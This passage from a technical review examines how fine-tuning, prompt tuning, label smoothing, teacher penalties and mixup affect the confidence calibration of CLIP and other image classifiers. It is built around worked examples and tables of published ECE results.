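TPT raised accuracy the most and had the second-highest ECE. It makes a batch of 64 images from each test image and changes the prompt to reduce prediction entropy. Entropy is lowest when any one class has all the probability, so TPT can raise confidence in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one. Later work suggests that this is avoidable. *D-TPT* (2025) adds a calibration term to test-time tuning and reports accuracy 0.7 points higher and ECE 1.1 points lower than zero-shot CLIP on the same four test sets, using ViT-B/16.

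### Norm or range?

Murugesan and colleagues disagree with *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which attributed overconfidence to the norm of the logits, the square root of the sum of their squares. Wei, Xie and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that the average norm kept rising during training, both on CIFAR-10 images and on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. To prevent this, they divided the logits by their norm during training, so that the loss could fall only through changes in the relative sizes of the logits. With a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of images from familiar classes, this reduced the share of images from unfamiliar classes that also passed from 50% to 16%.

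Murugesan and colleagues argue that the important quantity is the range, the largest logit minus the smallest. Their supporting propositions are that adding the same positive number to non-negative logits raises the norm but leaves every probability unchanged, and that multiplying the logits by a number above 1 raises both the range and the confidence. The second and third rows below illustrate these propositions using the logits in the first row.

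| Logits | Norm | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 3.2 | 3 | 84.4% |
| 13, 11, 10 | 19.7 | 3 | 84.4% |
| 6, 2, 0 | 6.3 | 6 | 98.0% |
| 3, 2, −5 | 6.2 | 8 | 73.1% |
| 3, −4, −5 | 7.1 | 8 | 99.9% |

The first proposition shows that a larger norm need not mean more confidence. The second is not evidence for the range over the norm, because multiplying the logits raises both. Wei and colleagues prove almost the same result in support of their own explanation. The range is not a reliable guide either. It is 8 in both of the last two rows, but confidence is 73.1% in one and 99.9% in the other. Confidence depends on how far the top logit is above each of the others, especially the closest ones.

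The measurements are better evidence against the norm as an explanation for the worse calibration. On the shifted images, the class scores of the adapted models with worse calibration had a larger average range than the zero-shot model's but a smaller norm.

The norm of CLIP's logits can shrink while the gaps between them grow, because the logits can have a high mean. Suppose 1,000 logits have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 2. Their norm is about 479. If adaptation lowers the mean to 10 and raises the standard deviation to 3, the norm falls to about 330 while the gaps grow by half. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the gaps, so the mean can drift without affecting it.

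The two findings can be reconciled. In a network with an ordinary trainable last layer, like the one Wei and colleagues used, the gradients on each image's logits sum to zero. The average logit therefore tends to stay near its starting value, usually close to zero, so the norm mostly measures how widely the logits spread around their average, whereas in CLIP it mostly measures the average itself. Subtracting the average logit before computing the norm would avoid this problem.

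### Rescaling each image to its zero-shot range

The correction that Murugesan and colleagues recommend gives each image's adapted logits the same range as its zero-shot logits:

$$z' = \frac{R_{\text{zero-shot}}}{R_{\text{adapted}}}\,(z - \min z) + \min z_{\text{zero-shot}}$$

Suppose the zero-shot logits for an image are 22, 20 and 18, and the adapted ones are 20, 14 and 10. The zero-shot range is 4 and the adapted range is 10, so the correction shrinks the adapted gaps to 40% of their size and produces 22, 19.6 and 18. Confidence falls from 99.7% to 90.2%, compared with 86.7% for the zero-shot model. The minimum logits in the formula don't affect the probabilities, so this is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image, which is 2.5 in this example. The correction needs no labelled images and leaves accuracy unchanged.

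In the table of ResNet-50 results, rescaling lowered ECE for every method. It cut the gap between CoOp's ECE and the zero-shot level from 3.8 points to 0.6, so the wider range accounts for most of CoOp's increase in ECE. The evidence is much weaker for TPT, whose ECE fell by only about 2 points and remained 8 points above the zero-shot level, even though each image now had its zero-shot range and accuracy was higher. TPT must also have changed how the logits are distributed within the range, as in the last two rows of the norm and range table.

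With ViT-B/16, TIP-Adapter did even worse. It had an ECE of 63.6%, and rescaling reduced this only to 44.4%.

Narrowing the range too far makes calibration worse. When Murugesan and colleagues halved the zero-shot range, CoOp's ECE rose from 7.8% to 24.4%, and with a quarter of the range it was 37.7%. Rescaling also depends on the zero-shot model being well calibrated. On ImageNet-A, the zero-shot ResNet-50 was very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 21.3%, and rescaling lowered CoOp's ECE only from 27.9% to 22.0%.

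Murugesan and colleagues also tried to control the logit range during training. One version, ZS-Norm, applies the formula above to the logits before computing the loss. Another adds a penalty for logits outside the zero-shot range. Both helped CoOp, but with ViT-B/16, ZS-Norm raised CLIP-Adapter's ECE from 7.8% to 12.5%. The researchers suspect that ZS-Norm doesn't stop the range from growing before normalisation.

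### When adaptation makes CLIP much more accurate

Zero-shot confidence is a sensible target if accuracy stays near its zero-shot level, as it mostly did on the four ImageNet test sets. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) retested the two training-time versions where accuracy rises much further. On each of 11 datasets, they trained the prompts on some of the classes and tested the models on those classes and on the rest. The new classes are not a distribution shift in the sense used so far, because the images come from the same source and the model receives the new class names at test time. The table shows average ECE with ViT-B/16, in per cent.

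| Method | Trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.58 | 4.43 |
| CoOp | 6.35 | 12.45 |
| CoOp, temperature scaling | 2.96 | 9.45 |
| CoOp, ZS-Norm | 13.48 | 7.14 |
| CoOp, range penalty | 9.27 | 5.20 |
| CoOp, Sharifdeen and colleagues' method | 2.93 | 4.79 |

ZS-Norm and the penalty improved calibration on new classes but worsened it on the trained ones. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, CoOp raised accuracy on the trained classes from 57% to 90%. Accuracy was still 90% with ZS-Norm, but ZS-Norm kept confidence too low, and ECE was 37%. Overconfidence can account for at most 10 of those points, because confidence can't exceed 100%, so at least 27 must come from underconfidence.

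Sharifdeen and colleagues add two terms to the loss instead. The first keeps the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one large on average and similar across images. The second keeps the mean and spread of the class text embeddings close to those of the original CLIP. Without the second term, widening the gaps can also make wrong predictions on new classes more confident.

They found that ordinary prompt tuning leaves CLIP *underconfident* on trained classes and overconfident on new ones. This is consistent with the gradient argument, which only gives the direction in which the loss falls. How far the gaps can grow depends on the parameters being trained. CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1 and prompt tuning leaves the logit scale fixed, so a prompt can't just multiply the logits and has to move the text embeddings instead.

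Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, derive limits on what such movements can do. If the angle between two class embeddings is $\theta$ and the logit scale is $\tau$, the gap between their logits is at most

$$2\tau \sin(\theta/2)$$

One proposed explanation for the underconfidence is that prompt tuning pulls class embeddings together, which limits the gap between their logits. With a scale of 100, two class embeddings 2° apart can have logits at most 3.5 apart, so the model can't make one class more than about 33 times as probable as the other. At 20°, however, the maximum gap is 35, which hardly restricts confidence, so the limit matters only for classes with almost identical embeddings.

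The same formula limits how much a logit can change when an embedding moves. A 5° shift can change the logit by up to 8.7, enough to multiply the odds between two classes by about 6,000. A prompt learned on one set of classes can therefore greatly inflate logits on another, even if it moves the embeddings only slightly.

### Changing the image network

The choice of parameters also matters in federated learning, in which many clients train on their own data and a server averages their updates. Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025), in *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, compared CoOp trained in one place with a federated version. On CIFAR-100, the federated version had an ECE of 9.3%, compared with 1.9% for the other, and its accuracy was 72% rather than 78%. Both used the same loss function, so hard labels alone don't determine how badly calibrated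 the model will be.

They then trained small added parts inside the image network instead of a prompt. One such method, AdaptFormer, reached 96.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ECE of 3.0%, compared with 92.4% and 4.9% for federated CoOp. Across several settings, AdaptFormer and two methods that make low-rank changes to the network's weights gave the best combination of accuracy and calibration.

AdaptFormer may have a lower ECE than the prompt only because it makes fewer errors, not because its predictions are more cautious. It misclassified 3.2% of the images, so overconfidence could account for at most 3.2 points of ECE. If its ECE of 3.0% was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 99.8%. An added loss term meant to improve calibration made almost no difference to either method.

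Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. The gradient argument still applies because it concerns the loss, not the network. But the network has many more ways to separate the training images, and its last layer can usually increase the logit scale directly.

Murugesan and colleagues did not test their correction on fully fine-tuned models, but the accuracies in the previous section suggest how it might affect them. Suppose rescaling returned average confidence to roughly the zero-shot level, which was close to zero-shot accuracy. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model would then have a confidence of about 50% and an accuracy of 37%, so it would still be overconfident by 13 points, down from more than 33. On ImageNet, confidence would be about 68% and accuracy 81%, so the model would be underconfident by 13 points. The correction would also require running the original image network alongside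 the fine-tuned one, because the two no longer produce the same embeddings.

### Keeping a model's early uncertainty

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) take the reference from an early stage of the same training run instead of a zero-shot model. They found that in several kinds of network, ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little.

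Some of the change was in the features. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, low-confidence images lay near the borders between classes at epoch 60, but almost none remained by epoch 200. Images the model had been unsure about earlier ended up with nearly the same confidence as the easy ones, and rescaling the scores with a single temperature couldn't restore the difference.

Their method saves a copy of the early model and penalises later predictions for moving away from its predictions. In terms of the gradient, this works like a soft label. If the penalty has weight $\alpha$ and the early model gave the classes probabilities $p^{\text{early}}$, the combined gradient is zero when

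$$p = \frac{y + \alpha\,p^{\text{early}}}{1 + \alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, an image whose correct class had an early probability of 0.6 gets a target of 0.933, and one with an early probability of 0.99 gets a target of 0.998. The less certain image gets a lower target, whereas label smoothing would give both the same one. A second penalty works similarly, using probabilities based on how close an image's early features are to each class's average features.

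Xie and colleagues fully fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, their method reduced ECE from 9.6% to 0.9%, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 1.9% to 0.5% and accuracy from 97.8% to 97.4%. They did not report results for ordinary mixup or label smoothing on this model. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, ECE was 9.2% with hard labels, 5.4% with mixup, 4.0% with label smoothing and 1.3% with their method. Using a late model as the reference instead of an early one raised their method's ECE to 6.2%, so the benefit came largely from the early model's uncertainty.

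The results for the fine-tuned ViT all come from in-distribution test images. For shifted images, Xie and colleagues tested ResNet-50 models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using versions of the test images with added noise, blur and other distortions. Their method had a lower ECE than most of the alternatives at every level of distortion.

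## Label smoothing while fine-tuning CLIP: calibration error measured

With hard labels, the loss never reaches its minimum, so training can keep widening the gaps between logits. Label smoothing puts the minimum at a finite gap. Oh and colleagues found that using label smoothing while fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet cut ECE by nearly half, both on ImageNet and on the five shifted test sets.

### Where the loss stops falling

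The gradient on each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. With label smoothing, every gradient is zero when the model gives the correct class a probability of $1-e+e/K$ and each wrong class $e/K$. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other by

$$\log\frac{1-e+e/K}{e/K}$$

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and $e = 0.1$, this gap is the natural logarithm of 9,001, or about 9.1, and the confidence is 0.9001. The table shows the loss on one training image at different gaps, assuming all 999 wrong classes have the same logit.

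| Gap | Confidence | Loss, hard label | Loss, smoothed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28.8% | 1.246 | 1.845 |
| 9.1 | 90.0% | 0.106 | 1.015 |
| 12 | 99.4% | 0.006 | 1.205 |
| 15 | Over 99.9% | 0.0003 | 1.499 |

Widening the logit gap from 9.1 to 12 lowers the loss on the hard label but raises it on the smoothed one. With the smoothed label, the gradient for the correct logit is +0.094 at a gap of 12, so the next step narrows the gap. CLIP can easily reach the target gap of 9.1 because, with a logit scale of 100, it requires a difference of only 0.091 in cosine similarity.

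As in the five-feature model, this target doesn't depend on the test images. With 1,000 classes, the target confidence is about 0.99 for $e = 0.01$ and 0.80 for $e = 0.2$. A model that is 90% confident is far too confident on ImageNet-A, where the standard fine-tuned model in this study was right 44% of the time. On images that it gets right 97% of the time, the same confidence is too low. (The target isn't a ceiling. It applies to training images, and the gap on a test image can be larger or smaller.)

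Label smoothing would make a perfectly calibrated model underconfident. Suppose a network can't tell some training images apart, and 80% of them show dogs. With hard labels, the loss is lowest when the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.80, which is correct. With a smoothing strength of $e = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the loss is lowest at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.0001, or about 0.72. So label smoothing improves calibration only if hard labels would have made the model overconfident, and the best strength depends on how overconfident it would have been.

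Holding confidence near its original level can also cause underconfidence, as ZS-Norm did on EuroSAT. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* reports that KgCoOp, another prompt-tuning method, causes underconfidence on the classes it was trained on.

### The effect on ECE

Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for 10 epochs, with a classification layer initialized from the text embeddings of the class names. The table gives results from the first version of their paper (2023), and the shifted figures are averages over the five sets. FLYP and CaRot are other fine-tuning methods, explained below.

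| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, shifted | ECE after temperature scaling, ImageNet | ECE after temperature scaling, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 58.4% | 0.057 | 0.084 | 0.056 | 0.075 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.5% | 57.5% | 0.088 | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.163 |
| Standard, label smoothing | 82.2% | 58.3% | 0.046 | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0.128 |
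| FLYP | 82.6% | 59.5% | 0.064 | 0.183 | 0.039 | 0.122 |
| FLYP, label smoothing | 82.7% | 59.8% | 0.046 | 0.130 | 0.043 | 0.115 |
| CaRot | 83.2% | 62.0% | 0.040 | 0.109 | 0.038 | 0.098 |

The 0.084 for the zero-shot model seems to be a mistake. Later versions give 0.074, which is the average of their figures for the five sets. With that correction, standard fine-tuning nearly tripled ECE on shifted images, and label smoothing removed about 70% of the increase.

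Label smoothing raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, so nearly all of the improvement in ECE came from changes in confidence. The choice of bins probably doesn't explain the improvement either, because the results for fine-tuned models hardly changed when the researchers computed ECE with bins that adapt to the data (*General Response*, their replies to reviewers of an earlier submission).

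Temperature scaling made the label-smoothed model slightly worse on both measures. Its shifted ECE rose from 0.115 to 0.128, probably because label smoothing had left the model a little underconfident on ImageNet. The fitted temperature would then be below 1, which would also raise confidence on the shifted images, where it was already too high. The small increase in ECE on ImageNet is possible because the temperature that minimizes cross-entropy does not necessarily minimize ECE.

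### Could temperature scaling do the same job?

In the first version, temperature scaling reduced the standard model's shifted ECE to 0.163, compared with 0.115 for label smoothing. In the version published at NeurIPS 2024, Oh and colleagues report 0.126 for temperature scaling. Its ECE on ImageNet also fell, from 0.063 to 0.046, the same as with label smoothing. The advantage of label smoothing on shifted images therefore shrank from 0.048 to 0.011. Oh and colleagues did not estimate error bars for these runs, which take a lot of compute, so the remaining difference may not be reliable.

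In a February 2024 version of their paper, Oh and colleagues fitted a separate temperature on each shifted set, which worked much better than using the one fitted on ImageNet. The standard model's average ECE fell to 0.070, slightly below the zero-shot model's. On ImageNet-A, ECE was 0.300 without correction, 0.180 with the ImageNet temperature and 0.078 with one fitted on ImageNet-A. Most of the measured error therefore came from the scale of the logits. But this correction needs labelled images from every shifted set, which engineers usually don't have.

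A reviewer objected that temperature scaling is more practical than a new training method. *General Response* reports an experiment in reply, using an unbalanced version of ImageNet with 5 to about 1,280 training images per class. The experiment does little to weaken the objection, since temperature scaling still cut the standard model's expected calibration error (ECE) under distribution shift from 0.227 to 0.121.

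They also fitted a temperature on deliberately distorted ImageNet images, a method from earlier work. Standard fine-tuning then had an ECE of 0.082 under distribution shift, lower than with label smoothing, but its ECE on ImageNet was 0.097. A temperature high enough for difficult images was probably too high for ordinary ones.

The same replies include mixup results that conflict with those of Lin and colleagues. In the replies, mixup lowered the standard model's ECE under shift only from 0.219 to 0.181, and lowered its accuracy under shift from 57.5% to 54.0%. Lin and colleagues found that mixup raised accuracy on the same five test sets, from 53.8% to 56.8%. The two hard-label baselines differ by almost four points, so the training settings can't have been identical, and the strength of the mixing may also have differed.

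### Label smoothing also changes the features

Temperature scaling acts on a finished model, but label smoothing affects every parameter during training. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton explained what it does to a network's last layer of features. Each class has a template, the list of weights $w_k$ that the network multiplies by an image's features $x$ to get the logit. The squared distance between the features and the template is

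$$\lVert x - w_k \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot w_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. If the templates have similar lengths, a higher logit for a class means the image is closer to that class's template. The smoothed loss is lowest when all the wrong logits are equal, so training pulls an image towards its own class's template and towards equal distances from all the others.

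Müller and colleagues chose three classes at a time and projected the features of their images onto the plane through the three classes' templates. The images formed broad clusters when the network was trained with hard labels, and much tighter clusters at the corners of a regular triangle when it was trained with label smoothing. This happened with three kinds of network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

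With hard labels, a dog that looks like a wolf can lie nearer to the wolves than other dogs do. The tight clusters produced by label smoothing remove much of this difference, which can make confidence less useful for telling right predictions from wrong ones.

*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduces the tighter clusters in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but interprets them differently. It points out that label smoothing also moves similar classes further apart, which should make them easier to distinguish. The two interpretations are compatible. If all classes end up about equally far apart, similar classes must move away from each other, and the features then carry less information about which classes are similar.

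*Label Smoothing++* (2025) finds the same even spacing on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and proposes a variant that keeps the clusters tight but preserves the relations between classes. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) finds that training with label smoothing on handwritten digits made most neurons in the last hidden layer each respond mainly to one digit.

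None of these experiments used a fine-tuned CLIP. In CLIP ViT-B/16, 1,000 class templates can't all be equally far apart, because that takes at least 999 dimensions and the model's embeddings have 512. Some classes have to stay closer together than others, so fine-tuning with label smoothing may preserve some of the similarities that CLIP learned during pretraining.

### Contrastive fine-tuning and a slowly changing teacher

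FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", is a method by Goyal and others that fine-tunes CLIP with its original pretraining loss. It turns each class name into a caption and trains both the image and text networks to match images with captions. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch of $B$ pairs, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j} \exp(s_{ij})} - \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j} \exp(s_{ji})}$$

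FLYP's contrastive loss has two parts, one for matching each image to its caption and one for matching each caption to its image. Both are cross-entropies with hard labels, so widening the gap between the correct pair's score and the others still lowers the loss. FLYP was better calibrated than standard fine-tuning, but its ECE under distribution shift was still 0.183. Adding label smoothing reduced this to 0.130, which is higher than the 0.115 for standard fine-tuning with label smoothing.

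Oh and colleagues propose CaRot, a method that adds soft labels from a second copy of CLIP, called the teacher. In their example, a dog photograph is harder to classify if the alternatives are cats and wolves than if they are cars and aeroplanes. A teacher's predictions can reflect this difference, which label smoothing ignores.

The teacher starts as the pretrained CLIP. After every 500 training steps, each of its parameters is set to about 90% of its old value plus 10% of the corresponding value in the model being trained. A penalty with weight $\lambda$ keeps that model's predictions close to the teacher's. This works like Xie and colleagues' penalty, with the teacher in place of an early copy of the model. The published version of CaRot uses $\lambda = 1.5$, so if the teacher gives the correct caption a probability of 0.6, the combined target from the label and the teacher is 0.76. If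 the teacher gives it 0.99, the target is 0.994.

The speed at which the teacher changes matters a great deal. The February version compares several speeds, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Teacher | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 59.5% | 0.064 | 0.183 |
| Updated every step | 82.5% | 59.4% | 0.065 | 0.184 |
| Updated every 500 steps | 83.4% | 62.2% | 0.041 | 0.092 |
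| Updated every 1,000 steps | 82.9% | 63.0% | 0.070 | 0.079 |
| Never updated | 78.5% | 62.0% | 0.126 | 0.094 |

A teacher updated at every step soon becomes almost identical to the model being trained, so its predictions add almost nothing. With an update every 500 steps over about 25,000 steps of training, the pretrained CLIP contributes roughly half of the teacher's parameter values after 3,500 steps, about 7% halfway through and less than 1% at the end. These figures assume that each update gives the old teacher a constant 90% weight. The weight is slightly lower at first, so the real shares fall a little faster. The pretrained model therefore has most of its influence early in training. A teacher that never changes limits how much the model can learn from ImageNet and probably leaves it underconfident there.

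### The published results

The published paper gives these figures. LP-FT, a method by Kumar and colleagues, trains the classification layer first. Lipsum-FT trains with cross-entropy plus a penalty based on random texts.

| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, shifted | ECE, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 58.4% | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.097 |
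| Standard fine-tuning | 81.5% | 57.5% | 0.088 | 0.219 | 0.300 |
| LP-FT | 82.5% | 59.9% | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.205 |
| FLYP | 82.7% | 59.4% | 0.064 | 0.184 | 0.244 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.038 | 0.091 | 0.129 |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 62.6% | 0.047 | 0.079 | 0.124 |

CaRot's ECE under distribution shift fell from 0.109 in the first version to 0.079 in the published version, close to the zero-shot level, while its ECE on ImageNet rose from 0.040 to 0.047. The published method has a stronger teacher penalty and a new constraint on the features, explained below. The published paper also argues that a teacher works better than label smoothing, which the first version presented as an easy remedy in its own right.

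In contrastive fine-tuning with the new constraint, label smoothing had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.126 under distribution shift, compared with 0.079 for the teacher. On ImageNet, both were at about 0.047. The teacher's advantage was largest on ImageNet-Sketch (0.070 against 0.153) and ObjectNet (0.108 against 0.199). Label smoothing was slightly better on ImageNet-R (0.053 against 0.058).

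With standard cross-entropy, the order was reversed. In the February version, label smoothing had a shifted ECE of 0.115 and the teacher 0.156, although the teacher gave higher accuracy on the shifted sets (60.5% against 58.3%). The teacher may have helped calibration less here because standard fine-tuning can use it in only one direction, to choose a class for each image. In contrastive fine-tuning, the teacher also helps choose an image for each caption, and Oh and colleagues found that this second direction did more for calibration. On this evidence, label smoothing is the better choice for an engineer who fine-tunes with ordinary cross-entropy and mainly cares about calibration. It also takes less compute because it needs no second model.

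CaRot's result also depends on the strength of the teacher penalty.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.138 |
| 1.0 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | 0.079 |
| 2.0 | 0.063 | 0.078 |

Oh and colleagues chose a strength of 1.5 using a property of the features on ImageNet, not the shifted test results. Choosing the strength with the lowest ECE on ImageNet would have led to 1.0 and a shifted ECE of 0.100, slightly worse than Lipsum-FT. As with label smoothing, the best strength differs between ordinary and shifted images.

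The benefit varied with model size. For the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, CaRot's shifted ECE was 0.074, almost the same as the zero-shot model's 0.071. For CLIP with a ResNet-50, it was 0.171, compared with 0.280 for standard fine-tuning and 0.096 for the zero-shot model. When the researchers trained only prompts with MaPLe, CaRot lowered shifted ECE from 0.097 to 0.087, compared with 0.071 for the zero-shot model.

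### A bound on calibration error under shift

The published paper also contains a theorem that limits calibration error on shifted images, mostly using quantities from the training source. It applies to a predictor $h$ that outputs one probability for a yes-or-no question. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shifted}}(h) \le \hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{ID}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + r_N$$

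$\varepsilon$ is the average squared difference between the predictor's output and that of a calibrated reference predictor. The first term on the right is this error on $N$ images from the training source. $\Delta$ is the lowest combined error that a single predictor achieves on the training-source and shifted images. It is the only term on the right that depends on the shifted images. The last term, $r_N$, shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. It is larger if the family of predictors is more flexible or if $\delta$ is smaller.

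In the second term, $d$ is the number of features, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after rescaling each feature to a variance of 1. $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero if some features are almost redundant. For example, if two features always rise and fall together in training, it's impossible to tell from the data which one matters, and a predictor may make errors when a shift separates them. CaRot uses its new constraint to increase $\sigma_{\min}$ and the teacher to reduce the calibration error on ImageNet.

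The theorem needs strong assumptions. The predictor must be a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, which is true of a linear classifier. Each feature on its own must have the same distribution in training and under shift, and every pair of features must follow a two-dimensional normal distribution. The proof also assumes that error under shift is at least as large as error on the training distribution. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't generally satisfy the normality assumption and that the bound looks quite loose.

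The bound gives no information because it holds for any predictor, however badly calibrated. After the rescaling, the singular values of the covariance matrix average 1, so the smallest can't exceed 1 and $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$. The error on the left is an average squared difference between probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. The proof loses the information when it replaces the difference between two errors, which is at most 1, with their ratio, which is at least 1 under the proof's assumption.

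The proof also makes a smaller error by applying the triangle inequality to squared differences, for which it doesn't hold. The squared difference between 0 and 1 is 1, but going through 0.5 gives 0.25 twice, or 0.5 in total. The February version avoided this problem by using absolute differences, and it used a measure of the distance between the two sets of images in place of $d/\sigma_{\min}$. That bound can be informative, but computing it requires shifted images. The first version had no theorem.

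The two quantities may still be useful guides, even though the theorem guarantees nothing. Oh and colleagues trained 111 small networks on artificial data and found that the average of calibration error on the training source and $1/\sigma_{\min}$ correlated strongly with calibration error under shift. In CLIP, however, nearly all of the improvement came from the teacher, and adding the constraint raised ECE under shift from 0.077 to 0.079.

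## Mixup: why mixing the labels matters more than mixing the images

Label smoothing gives every image of a dog the same soft label, while a mixup label depends on what is in the blended image. *mixup* (2017), which introduced the method, describes this link between image and label as an advantage over label smoothing. Later experiments suggest that most of the drop in confidence comes from mixing the labels, although blending the images can also improve calibration.

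### One training step

Suppose mixup combines a dog image and a cat image, with a weight of $\lambda = 0.8$ on the dog. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the dog image and 50 in the cat image becomes 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170. The mixed image looks like a dog with a faint cat over it, and its label for dog, cat and fox is (0.8, 0.2, 0).

Suppose the model gives this image logits of 3 for the dog, 1 for the cat and 0 for the third class, so its probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. With a hard label for the dog, the next training step would raise the dog logit. With the mixed label, the gradients are 0.044, −0.086 and 0.042, so the step lowers the dog logit and raises the cat logit. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 when the dog is four times as probable as the cat, which is a logit gap of about 1.4.

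The fox still has a target of 0, so this step doesn't limit how far the fox logit can fall, whereas label smoothing would. Mixup limits it in other steps, when it blends dogs with foxes.

How soft the labels are depends on α.

| α | Average weight of the larger share | Images with more than 99% from one source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2% |

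At α = 1, almost none of the training images look like ordinary photographs. Many do at α = 0.2, but the average label is still as soft as with a label smoothing strength of 0.1.

### Why confidence falls on unmixed images

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, showed that this comparison with label smoothing is exact for the average label. They split mixup into a fixed change and random noise. If $\bar\theta$ is the average weight in the table, the fixed change moves every image and label towards the average of the training set:

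$$x' = \bar{x} + \bar\theta\,(x - \bar{x}), \qquad y' = \bar{y} + \bar\theta\,(y - \bar{y})$$

When the classes are equally common, the second formula is label smoothing with $e = 1 - \bar\theta$. At α = 1, a dog's label becomes (0.833, 0.083, 0.083), and each step adds noise to it. In the example above, the noise is (−0.033, 0.117, −0.083), which moves the label towards the cat. The noise in the image also moves the image towards the cat. Adding independent noise to images and labels would not produce this match.

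A network trained with mixup could in principle recognise an unmixed image and give it a probability of 1, so the soft average label doesn't fully explain the lower confidence. But to do this and still match the labels on blends, its logits would have to change very unevenly. When a dog is blended with a cat, the gap between the two logits has to be 1.1 at a dog weight of 0.75, 2.2 at 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and infinite for the unmixed dog. Much of the increase has to happen very close to the unmixed image. A network whose logits change smoothly will tend to fall short there, especially at α = 1, when it gets few examples from that region.

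The model also learns from images with less contrast than real ones, since blending pulls every image towards the average. Carratino and colleagues therefore proposed reducing the contrast of each test image to match training, then dividing the logits by $\bar\theta$, which multiplies them by 1.33 at α = 1. They tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table shows ECE in per cent. ImageNet-C consists of artificially distorted ImageNet photographs.

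| Test set | α = 0.25 | α = 0.25, corrected | α = 0.5 | α = 0.5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.4 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 6.5 | 10.4 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 36.3 | 43.2 | 31.6 | 43.2 |

At α = 0.5, the correction removed more than half of the error on ImageNet, which suggests that plain mixup had left the model underconfident there. The same correction made calibration worse on all three shifted sets, where the low confidence had been useful. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) makes the same point about distorted CIFAR images. Models become more overconfident as the distortion gets stronger, so a method that pushes them towards underconfidence does little harm there.

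### A theory with two classes

The analysis by Carratino and colleagues covers only in-distribution data and doesn't prove that mixup improves calibration. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) does prove this, but for a much simpler classifier.

The analysis uses two equally common classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An image $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, equal to $y\mu$ plus normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each number. The classifier estimates $\mu$ by averaging $y x$ over $n$ training images and uses the estimate $w$ to compute the log-odds of the first class, $2\,w \cdot x/\sigma^2$.

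These log-odds would be correct if $w$ equalled $\mu$. But $w$ also contains noise from the training images, which makes it too long. When $d$ and $n$ are large, the log-odds are too large by a factor of about

$$1 + \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n\,\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

The classifier is therefore overconfident, and more so when it has many parameters for each training image. Mixup shortens $w$. With balanced classes, it multiplies $w$ by approximately

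$$\frac{\alpha + 1}{2\alpha + 1}$$

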